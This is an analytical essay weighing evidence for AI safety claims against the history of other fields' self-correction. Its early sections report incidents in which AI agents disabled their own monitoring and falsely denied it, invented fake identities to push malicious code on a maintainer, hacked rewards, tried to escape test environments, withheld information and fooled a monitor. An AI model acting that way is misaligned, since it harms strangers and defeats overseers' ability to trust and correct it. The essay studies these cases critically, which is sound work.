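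Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar surprise. Its *Incident Report*, published in August, states that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs.

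That rate is high, but it comes from one difficult hacking task with the usual safeguards switched off. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other break-ins as severe as the four. That is reassuring, but it doesn't give a rate either, because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed possible signs of internet access.

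An experiment has also identified one possible cause. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 of its real training tasks in which cheating could earn the reward. According to ITmedia's Japanese report on the work, *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘*, the model then tried in simulations to break out of its test environment, attack other systems and rewrite its own reward. It had done nothing comparable before the training.

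The first claim therefore has good evidence, and even hostile critics accept a version of it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) had already called reward hacking of this kind "certainly concerning", though they disagree with the field about how much worse it could get.

### False denials and fake identities

Concealment is harder to establish because people and machines both say false things by mistake. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything in its four cases, but two other incidents from 2026 are more troubling.

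In October OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring during routine coding work. One took an old instruction not to send messages as a reason to switch off alerts to the security team. The other removed a monitor while copying a program, then told the user it had not, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that the company was testing whether its models tend to avoid oversight and look for excuses to do so.

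The agent's false denial of the removal could have been a lie or an error. OpenAI has found that its models get worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so an agent might also lose track of what it has removed. To find out, researchers could rerun the agent from the moment of the question, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and check whether it still denies the removal when it can see the record of its action.

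The deception in AISI's tests is much harder to explain as forgetfulness. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone. AISI cannot say when the agent believed its victims were real people, or how far it thought it was in a fictional exercise.

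These victims were strangers, but researchers in the field most fear a model that deceives its own developers. Evidence of such deception comes mostly from staged tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes experiments with Apollo Research in which the model o3 deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information 13 per cent of the time. Special training cut this to 0.4 per cent, but OpenAI warned that models may behave better when they can tell they are being tested. The reruns hinted at a similar effect in Mythos 5, which admitted possible real-world harm in 27 per cent of answers when the question was presented as a private note that its operators would not read, and in 13 per cent otherwise.

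The record of real cases must also be incomplete, because developers never learn of successful concealment. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the PyPI case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the episode as a simulation.

### Washoe, Nim and research on scheming

A year before AISI's incident, researchers at the same institute warned the field against seeing covert plans where there were none. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compared research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers do not want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

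Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe in a trailer, dressed her in clothes, and taught her American Sign Language. She learned to use 132 signs in the first few years. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", apparently inventing a name for it. A gorilla called Koko reportedly learned over 1,000 signs, and by 1978 linguists and primatologists thought they were close to a breakthrough.

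Herbert Terrace of Columbia University shared the excitement. He named his own chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky and hoped that Nim would one day interpret for wild apes in Africa. But Terrace also filmed Nim's sessions with his trainers and counted the signs, and the videos showed the trainers unconsciously prompting Nim to make the right ones. Nim's longest famous "sentence" was 16 signs begging for an orange, with no grammar. A simpler explanation was that apes had learned to keep signing until somebody gave them what they wanted. After Terrace published, funders withdrew from the whole field.

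Summerfield and colleagues thought that research on scheming was repeating four of the same mistakes.

| Mistake | Apes | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on anecdotes | Washoe's "water bird" | GPT-4's famous lie to a gig worker that it was blind |
| Lacking controls | Nobody worked out how often apt signs would occur by chance | A model that followed an order to answer wrongly became evidence that models hide their abilities |
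| Lacking a clear theory | Researchers assumed they would know language when they saw it | Nobody has agreed what separates scheming from following instructions |
| Overinterpreting | Trainers took begging for sentences | One paper used the word "pretending" and its relatives 137 times |

The story that GPT-4 set out to hire a human to get past a test that blocks bots was exaggerated in retelling. A researcher had suggested the hiring website and did the browsing, because the model could not.

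In some shutdown experiments, researchers told a model to finish its task at all costs and also to let itself be switched off, then reported with alarm that it sometimes avoided shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues pointed out that a model might waver in the same way if told to recommend one dessert and then told that another was better, which nobody would call a threat to humanity. They did not rule out scheming, and wanted better methods because they took the danger seriously.

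The 2026 incidents answer one of the critics' complaints well. The critics had objected that researchers used elaborate stories to steer models towards blackmail or sabotage, so the results showed little about behaviour outside those stories. Nobody scripted the fake GitHub identities. AISI admits that faulty instructions in some runs pressured the agent by making it think the task had no permitted solution, but in other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had everything it needed.

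The complaint about controls is also much weaker now, at least against Anthropic. Its researchers compared reruns with and without a change in the evidence, and compared a model before and after training on tasks that reward cheating. Terrace's exciting finding disappeared when he looked more closely at the recordings, but when Anthropic looked more closely at the transcripts, what had seemed to be an accident turned out to be something worse.

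Anecdotal evidence remains a problem because companies choose which incidents to disclose. According to CTech, OpenAI officials learned weeks before the public did that their agents had taken over a German wiki, and the company says the industry has no clear standards for disclosing such cases. Outsiders have begun to check some incidents. METR and Redwood Research investigated one of OpenAI's incidents and published their own report, and METR has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents.

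The theory has improved least. OpenAI can't explain its agent's denial, AISI can't say what its agent took to be real, and Anthropic's tools for reading a model's internal state gave only weak hints. Summerfield and colleagues compared a model to an actor playing a gangster, since an audience can learn little about the actor's own character from the role. This is a fair warning against inferring a model's motives from its behavior, but a security company may not care much whether a model that entered its database was playing a role.

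### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best evidence for the third claim comes from METR, which published an assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026 after seeing internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with the research. Outsiders cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That may be true, but it leaves critics in the same position as people who could not read RAND's classified base study.

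A randomised trial would be easier to judge, but it has become hard to run. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, describes a METR trial in which AI tools from early 2025 seemed to slow experienced programmers down a little. When researchers tried again with tools from late 2025, participants dropped out or changed what they worked on because they were afraid of doing their normal tasks without AI. Their reluctance shows that they valued the tools, but it doesn't measure how much faster the tools made them.

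Doubts about the third claim mostly concern how far the acceleration can go. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers.

Both findings can be right. Suppose half of the work in AI research consists of well-specified tasks, and AI does them instantly while people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes twice as fast, and it can't go any faster until AI gets better at the other half. So the third claim looks true as it stands, but the stronger version, which predicts explosive progress, depends on AI gaining abilities that Kapoor and colleagues did not find in their experiments.

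### Whether present methods will keep working

Researchers can't test today's alignment methods on systems that don't exist yet, but they can check whether the tests a model passes before release predict its behavior afterwards. In 2026, they sometimes didn't. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed in ways the company's tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access. Anthropic admits that its pre-release testing gave no warning of misalignment as severe as it found in Mythos 5.

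OpenAI then turned its incidents into new tests and found that models that improved on these tests also behaved more safely in real use. In a simulated copy of the PyPI case, two newer Claude models took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models took these actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 per cent figure is hard to interpret.

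Barnett and colleagues, whose company Mechanize draws accusations that its work will destroy the world, think this is how every technology becomes safe. Engineers release something, see what goes wrong and fix it. Their main opponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that the method must eventually break down:

1. While an AI is weak, its developers can survive its failures and correct them.
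2. Once an AI is strong enough to defeat humanity, the first serious failure is also the last.
3. Alignment methods must therefore work at the first attempt on a system more powerful than any that engineers could safely test them on.

Barnett and colleagues reply that there is no sharp line between weak and strong AI systems. They give the example of Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world, and say AI systems will probably pass through a similar middle stage, in which people can still notice and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the speed of AI progress matters little, just as it would matter little to people trying to enslave dragons whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly.

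A slow transition surely helps, but only if the failures of moderately capable systems resemble those of the strongest ones. The failures recorded in 2026 partly support each side. They came early enough to fix, and developers fixed some of them. But nobody had tested for them beforehand, and they harmed strangers' computers first.

The two sides also disagree about how closely training controls a model's goals. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which gave people a taste for ice cream that nobody could have predicted. Barnett and colleagues object that evolution can adjust only the genome, while training directly adjusts every connection in a neural network. They therefore compare training to an upbringing, in which a child surrounded by people who condemn lending at interest will probably condemn it too.

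They seem to be right that the evolutionary comparison is loose. But a model learns from what its training rewards, which may differ from what its developers meant to reward. ITmedia reports that when Anthropic reviewed its training tasks in April 2026, more than 10 per cent had faults such as broken instructions or rewards for cheating.

There is good evidence that current AI safety methods sometimes fail and that current tests miss some problems. This makes it plausible that the methods will fail on much more capable systems, but it does not establish that they will.

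### Extinction and the charge of unfalsifiability

The fifth claim requires all of this, and also that a system pursue a goal that conflicts with human survival, become powerful enough to win, and get that far before anybody stopped it. In the 2026 incidents, models did harm without any goal beyond the task they were doing. The incidents make it easier to imagine how a much stronger model could do enormous harm in the same way, but nobody has observed the later steps.

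Barnett and colleagues say that the theory behind Yudkowsky and Soares's warnings is unfalsifiable because it fits anything that happens. Under the theory, they argue, misbehaviour is evidence of a model's alien drives, while friendliness is little evidence against them because the model was trained to act friendly. By the same reasoning, they write, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares's examples of misbehaviour, such as blackmail and antisemitism, are distinctly human. Popper had earlier criticised Freud's theories as unfalsifiable.

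Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum gave two main replies to the essay. The first was that an argument about a future system can be sound without experiments, and that some dangers may not appear until models are very capable. Barnett and colleagues had anticipated part of this, asking only for a theory that makes some testable prediction about earlier systems, not for a hostile superintelligence as proof. The second reply was that an AI's preferences need not be alien to be dangerous, since a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be alarming enough. This is the stronger objection, because a model with human vices could still be dangerous if it were much more powerful than any person.

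The charge of untestability fits Yudkowsky and Soares better than it fits the field as a whole. In 2016 "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" named reward hacking and harmful side effects as problems to expect from capable systems, and researchers have since found both. Grünbaum argued of Freud that some parts of a sweeping theory may be testable even if its author avoids tests. Those who expect extinction could say which behaviours they expect from the next few generations of models, how often, and what result would make them less worried.

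For now, the size of the danger is a matter of expert judgement, and experts can disagree as widely as Alexander and Habryka do about how hard alignment is. Evidence like that of 2026 cannot settle such disagreements, because people start from very different prior odds, as they did with psi. Nobody knows how much more likely the incidents are in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that isn't, but suppose they are three times as likely. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent should then raise it to 25 per cent, while someone who started at 0.1 per cent should raise it to only 0.3 per cent.

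### How good is the field's judgement?

If the gravest claims rest on experts, it matters how carefully those experts check one another. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot audit of ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine seriously discussed their own limitations.

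With only ten papers, the true share with independent checks could be as high as 27.8 per cent. Navaie alone scored the papers and has an interest in the result, having proposed a code of conduct that would require such checks. The measure is also harsh, because other researchers usually replicate a study after it appears, so a new paper can seldom cite a replication of itself. The audit did not compare these papers with others in computer science, where replication is also uncommon. Navaie calls the figures indicative, and a study of at least 30 papers with a second scorer is under way.

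In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published TASTE, a test of whether a judge can tell a better proposal for safety research from a worse one. It contains 92 pairs of proposals labelled by experts. Baig and colleagues estimated that humans match the labels 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model matched them 60 per cent of the time, and guessing would give 50 per cent.

If one expert set each label and another tried to match it, 77 per cent agreement could mean that each picks the truly better proposal about 87 per cent of the time, which would be impressive. But two experts who share a mistaken preference could agree just as often, much as psychoanalysts who trained at the same institute probably agreed about what dreams meant. Nobody has shown that the preferred proposals led to better research. With so few pairs, chance could also move an estimate like this by eight or nine percentage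 points in either direction. A better test would ask experts to pick the successful proposals from a set of old ones without knowing how they turned out.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, argues that governments should regulate AI without waiting for clear proof of harm. The companies do much of the research and have reasons to withhold bad results, and tobacco firms spent decades exploiting the demand for more proof. She favours independent institutes to study the dangers and rules about process, such as requiring developers to register models and document risky behaviour. Such rules produce evidence, so they are easier to justify than a ban if the core claims turn out to be wrong.

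Dario Amodei of Anthropic also wants to start with transparency laws and add stricter ones once there is evidence to design them well. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* objects that this is too slow by Amodei's own forecast, which puts powerful AI only one or two years away. The objection is good if the forecast is right. But a government that hurries may write strict-looking rules that do nothing, which was Amodei's reason for caution.

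Planned Obsolescence accepts that science should have conservative standards of evidence, and says that loosening them would lead to vaccine bans sooner than to thoughtful AI policy. But science is slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming from carbon dioxide in 1896, and scientists took about eighty years to reach something like a consensus. Planned Obsolescence says that applying the same standards to AI has "a serious chance of getting us killed", but also that researchers could agree on enough in time, because there is now so much AI misbehaviour to study.

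"AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, warned that drastic policies based on fears of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to resemble electricity or the internet. It predicted that AI's economic effects would take decades.

In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues restated this position with more emphasis on how much AI might advance. They call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they think slow change in people and organisations will limit the pace of AI's effects more than AI's abilities will. They want many defences against AI's dangers, of which alignment is only one, and consider society's resilience the most neglected.

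Resilience is useful whether or not the fourth and fifth claims are true. Better security protects a software project from human criminals as well as from stray agents. It would be much less useful against a system that could defeat every defence at once, and the two sides disagree about whether anybody will build one. In AISI's incident, a human maintainer looked at the agent's code and refused it. AISI says that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on somebody being vigilant.

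## How often established fields correct themselves, and what helps

AI safety has had little time to correct its mistakes, so older fields are a better guide to how often correction happens. Nobody has measured the rate for whole fields, but researchers have counted individual failures, such as medical practices that failed a later trial and published findings that failed to replicate. These counts suggest that well-established fields hold many mistaken beliefs, partly because most claims are never tested a second time.

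### Medical practices that failed later trials

Medicine has about as much institutional standing as a field can get, and randomised trials can show whether many of its practices work. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, looked for "medical reversals", meaning practices already in use that turned out to be no better than doing less or than an older treatment. They went through 7,036 articles published in three leading journals between 2003 and 2017, and narrowed them down in steps:

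1. They kept the 3,017 articles that reported randomised trials of a medical practice.
2. They removed 1,373 trials of new practices that doctors did not yet use outside research.
3. They removed 1,229 trials in which an established practice did well or the result was unclear.
4. Of the 415 that remained, they removed 19 because a systematic review contradicted the trial.

This left 396 reversals. One concerned thigh-length compression stockings, which guidelines recommended to prevent blood clots after a stroke. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, 10 per cent of those who wore the stockings got clots, compared with 10.5 per cent of those who did not, and the stockings caused more adverse events.

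The reversals make up 13 per cent of all the trials, or 24 per cent of the 1,644 trials that tested established practices. Neither figure is an error rate for medicine as a whole. Researchers probably prefer to test practices they already doubt, and journal editors may prefer to publish surprising results, both of which would make the figures too high. The figures also exclude practices that nobody has tested, whose quality is unknown.

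The definition of a reversal is also rather broad. In one trial of yearly mammograms for women in their forties, deaths from breast cancer were 17 per cent lower with screening, with a plausible range from 34 per cent lower to 4 per cent higher. Herrera-Perez and colleagues counted this as a reversal because the difference was not statistically significant, but the result is compatible with a worthwhile benefit. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals and were inconclusive or unavailable for the rest.

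Some of the same researchers then searched the 2009 to 2018 issues of three cancer journals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* (Haslam, Gill and colleagues, 2021) reports 64 reversals in 1,542 trials, or 4 per cent. Two thirds of the trials tested new treatments, so the low figure doesn't support the researchers' inference that most cancer practices have evidence behind them. Among the 495 trials of established practices, 13 per cent ended in a reversal, and again nobody knows how the practices without trials would fare.

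They also found that doctors had been using the practice for a median of at least nine years before the trial that went against it, and for 50 years in one case.

Intensive care seems to have the same shortage of replication studies. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* describes a review by Niven and colleagues of 158 intensive-care practices that had been tested in randomised trials. Researchers had tried to reproduce the results for only 66 of these practices, and in 56 per cent of those cases the effects were inconsistent with the original study.

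### Repeating published findings

The largest recent check on the social sciences found similar results. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 positive findings from 164 papers in fields such as economics, education, psychology and political science. The repeat studies were nearly always large enough to detect an effect of the original size. Only 49 per cent of the papers replicated, and the typical effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the repeats.

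A replication can fail because of its own flaws, and some shrinkage in effect sizes was inevitable because the team chose only positive findings. The success rate also ranged from 29 to 75 per cent across 13 definitions of success. Still, these disciplines have plenty of professorships and textbooks, and their standing clearly does not guarantee that a given finding in their journals is right.

It matters who repeats an experiment. In *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results*, Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans (2019) studied 51,292 published claims that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. They compared these claims with a very large set of experiments that robots had carried out without regard to published findings. Since there are only two possible directions, about half the claims would match the robots' results by chance.

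Claims with little support in the literature, nearly all of them from a single paper, matched 19 per cent more often than chance. Claims with about seven supporting papers matched 45.5 per cent more often than chance, so confirmation is generally informative. But when a tightly connected group of authors had produced all the supporting papers, a widely confirmed claim matched about as often as a claim from one paper. Papers that shared authors agreed with each other 99 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for papers by separate teams.

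The robots' data are noisy, and most of the effects did not hold up across different cells and doses. The causation could also run partly the other way, since true claims may be easier for separate teams to confirm. The results are still good evidence for defining a settled claim as one that outside critics accept. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) argues more generally that as people in a field come to share methods, assumptions and data, they confirm one another's findings more often, whether or not those findings would hold up elsewhere.

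### What happens after a star scientist dies

If separate teams are so useful, it is a problem when they stay away. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this claim in the life sciences. From a list of 12,935 elite scientists, it identified 452 who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

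They defined a subfield as the papers that a medical library's software lists as similar in topic to one of the star's recent papers. This gave 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They matched these with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive, choosing papers from the same journal and year with similar numbers of authors and citations. The two groups followed similar trends before the deaths, so a difference afterwards is probably an effect of the death.

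Compared with the matched subfields, the star's former co-authors published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield after the death. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6 per cent more, and within five years they had made up the whole loss. Most of them were newcomers, not old rivals. The number of their papers among the most-cited 1 per cent of biomedical papers rose by 38 per cent, while the number in the least-cited three quarters hardly changed.

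So outsiders had good ideas for these subfields but did not pursue them there while the star was alive. The stars were rarely in a position to block them directly. In their last five years, only three of the 452 sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the prospect of challenging a star was enough to deter outsiders. In support of this, the number of papers by outsiders rose by 13 per cent after the death of a star with above-median citations, but by only 4 per cent, which could be chance, after the death of a less-cited one.

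Fear may not be the whole explanation. The contrast was even larger when the team sorted the stars by grant money, at 18 per cent for the better-funded half and 1 per cent for the others. A scientist with large grants is a serious competitor for funds as well as an intimidating critic, and the data cannot easily separate these two ways in which a star's standing had kept outsiders away.

This evidence concerns new ideas more than corrected errors, because the newcomers' papers mostly did not overturn what the subfield had believed. The newcomers also published no more in total than before, so their work in the subfield replaced work they would otherwise have done in others. Azoulay and colleagues add that some gatekeeping may help a young field, because people can build on shared assumptions without repeatedly debating them. The study covers only the life sciences, where most researchers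 work in small, specialised groups. Fields that need a particle accelerator or a very large computer may behave differently.

### Whether funding unproved work pays off

Some evidence supports funding research that experts rate poorly. In *What if the NIH had been 40% smaller?*, Clancy describes a study of NIH grants awarded from 1980 to 2007, conducted with Azoulay, Danielle Li and Bhaven Sampat. They used reviewers' scores to identify the grants that a 40 per cent smaller budget would have left unfunded, then looked for links between those grants and later drugs.

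Times Higher Education's *‘Alternative history’ shows half of drugs affected by smaller NIH* reports that, of 557 drugs approved between 2000 and 2023, 286 (51 per cent) were linked by citations to research funded by lower-rated NIH grants. Those drugs were no less valuable than the others. Only 14 drugs had a patent that directly acknowledged such a grant.

The two numbers are so far apart because a citation is weak evidence that a drug depended on a paper. A patent can cite dozens of papers, and the drug might well have appeared without any particular one. The study does suggest that reviewers are not very good at predicting which projects will matter. But it covered proposals in established fields that had passed review, so it is of little help in deciding whether to fund a field whose core claim is in doubt.

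The usual example of a funder successfully backing a whole new field is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for molecular biology under Warren Weaver. Fifteen of the 18 Nobel Prizes for molecular biology by 1965 went to people the foundation had supported, on average about twenty years earlier. But a funder that supports most of the good people in a field will have supported most of its prizewinners, whether or not they needed the money. Estimating the return would require comparing a full list of the unproved fields that funders backed with a list of those they turned down, and nobody seems to have done this.

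### The cases side by side

Without such a list, the historical cases can at least suggest what to look for. The table adds AI safety for comparison.

| Field | Who granted standing | Was a decisive test possible? | Who ran it, and how long it took | What happened to the claim | What happened to the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychoanalysis | Medical schools, army, federal government | Yes for the treatment, harder for the theory | Mostly psychodynamic therapists, starting nearly 60 years after the first clinic | Related therapies help; the theory is unproved | Lost psychiatry, survives as therapy |
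| Parapsychology | The AAAS, a private bequest | Yes, for one effect at a time | Believers and sceptics jointly, 54 years after the AAAS vote | Bem's effect disappeared; telepathy lacks a test as large | Small, with respectable methods |
| Fingerprints | Courts | Yes | A team working with the FBI, 100 years after the first ruling | Real skill, but not infallible | Secure |
| Bite marks | Courts | Yes | Various researchers from 1975; official review 41 years later | Failed | Discredited among scientists, not yet gone from courts |
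| Nuclear strategy | Air Force, Pentagon, universities | No | Nobody | Unsettled | Established |
| Bioethics | Foundations, Congress, courts, medical schools | Only for practical effects | Medical researchers, 34 years after the first institute | Shorter stays for dying patients; moral expertise not shown | Secure |
| Climate science | Governments | Yes, but slowly | Physicists; "unequivocal" 33 years after the IPCC began | Right | Secure, though recently short of American money |
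| Molecular nanotechnology | Hardly anyone | Yes, by building an assembler | Nobody has managed it | Unsettled | Small; others took over its name |
| Cryonics | Hardly anyone | Yes, by reviving somebody | Nobody; experiments on organs and tissue only | Unsettled | Small |
| AI safety | Donors, companies, universities, governments | Yes for the milder claims | Companies, government testers and outside evaluators, within a few years | Milder claims supported; extinction unsettled | Growing fast |

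The delays have little to do with how hard the tests were. Researchers could have tested fingerprint examiners in 1911 with prints from known people, which police forces already had. Climate scientists needed satellites and decades of data, yet they finished their tests in a third of the time.

Four explanations seem plausible, but the cases can't clearly show which of them are right. An outcome counts as good here if people learned whether the field's core claim was true and acted on the answer, even if the claim turned out to be false. Climate science had most of the advantages and the psychoanalytic institutes had few, so the contrast between them fits nearly any explanation.

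### Whether outsiders can run the tests

Independent checking is probably the best-supported explanation for why some fields correct themselves, because Danchev and colleagues found the same pattern across thousands of claims. Climate science is the best example. Richard Muller could check the temperature record without anyone's permission, and he changed his mind after doing so. Deterrence theorists, by contrast, had no experiment to offer, and the Air Force classified much of the material they had.

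A test that outsiders can run can show whether a field's claim is true, but it doesn't ensure that institutions act on the result. Anyone with some pigskin, a camera and a few volunteers could test bite-mark examiners, and the results from 1975 were very poor, yet courts continued to convict people on bite-mark evidence. Similarly, medical schools kept hiring psychoanalysts after Eysenck published his figures in 1952.

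### Whether income depends on the answer

People who will be paid whatever a test shows have less reason to avoid it. The Koestler bequest funded a chair of parapsychology at Edinburgh whether or not psi existed, and the Koestler unit there later set up a study registry that made the field's results look worse.

The medical reversals show a similar pattern. Funders outside industry paid for 64 per cent of the trials that Herrera-Perez and colleagues classed as reversals. Industry alone paid for 9 per cent, although it funded between 35 and 49 per cent of registered trials over much of the same period. In cancer, industry helped pay for 41 per cent of the reversal trials but 78 per cent of randomised trials overall.

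Some of this gap has an innocent explanation. Companies mostly test new drugs, and many of the reversals concerned operations, vitamins or exercise programmes that no drug company sells. Companies also paid for nine of the 11 cancer trials that reversed the use of a targeted drug, perhaps because nobody else could afford to. But a company that already sells a treatment has little to gain from testing it again.

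Fingerprint identification is the exception. The FBI helped test the method even though its reputation and its examiners' careers depended on it. The bureau did so after the Mayfield case had embarrassed it publicly, when refusing to test the method had begun to look worse than a bad result. A financial interest in the result can therefore delay a test for a century without preventing it.

### Whether the claim can fail in parts

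A field can admit a mistake more easily when its other claims don't depend on the mistaken one. Fingerprint examiners claimed that they could match prints and that they never made errors. Tests refuted the second claim but largely supported the first, so courts could in principle continue to allow examiners to testify while barring them from claiming to be infallible. If the two claims had been inseparable, judges would have had to either throw out a useful method or ignore its errors. Similarly, the IPCC could withdraw its false date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers without changing its evidence on the cause of warming.

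Splitting a claim into parts helps only if people judge each part on its own evidence. In nuclear strategy, Wohlstetter's team had good evidence that Soviet bombs could destroy American bombers on the ground, but almost none about what would deter a Soviet leader. The success of the first claim helped make the reputation of people who then advised on both questions. Psychodynamic therapists may benefit in a similar way when trials show that patients improve and the public gives Freud's theory some of the credit.

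### Whether critics hold posts inside the field

Critics who work inside a field have the access and training to examine its claims, and colleagues find it harder to dismiss their criticism as ignorance. Outside critics may lack data or not bother. In a recent example from AI safety, Summerfield and colleagues were working at Britain's AI Security Institute when they compared research on AI scheming with the failed attempts to teach apes language. Some evidence published a year later included the controls they had asked for, though nobody has shown that their paper was the reason.

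The study of star scientists also gives this idea some support. After a star died, the number of papers by outsiders rose by about 14 per cent in subfields where few or none of the star's collaborators had served on NIH grant panels. Azoulay and colleagues could not detect a rise where more of them had served, but few subfields were in that group, and the researchers caution that this is only a correlation.

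Psychoanalysis also had internal critics, including Edward Glover and Anna Freud, but they did not stop the institutes from lengthening the training analysis. They had no study of whether a longer analysis produced better analysts, only their opinions against those of the people who ran the training.
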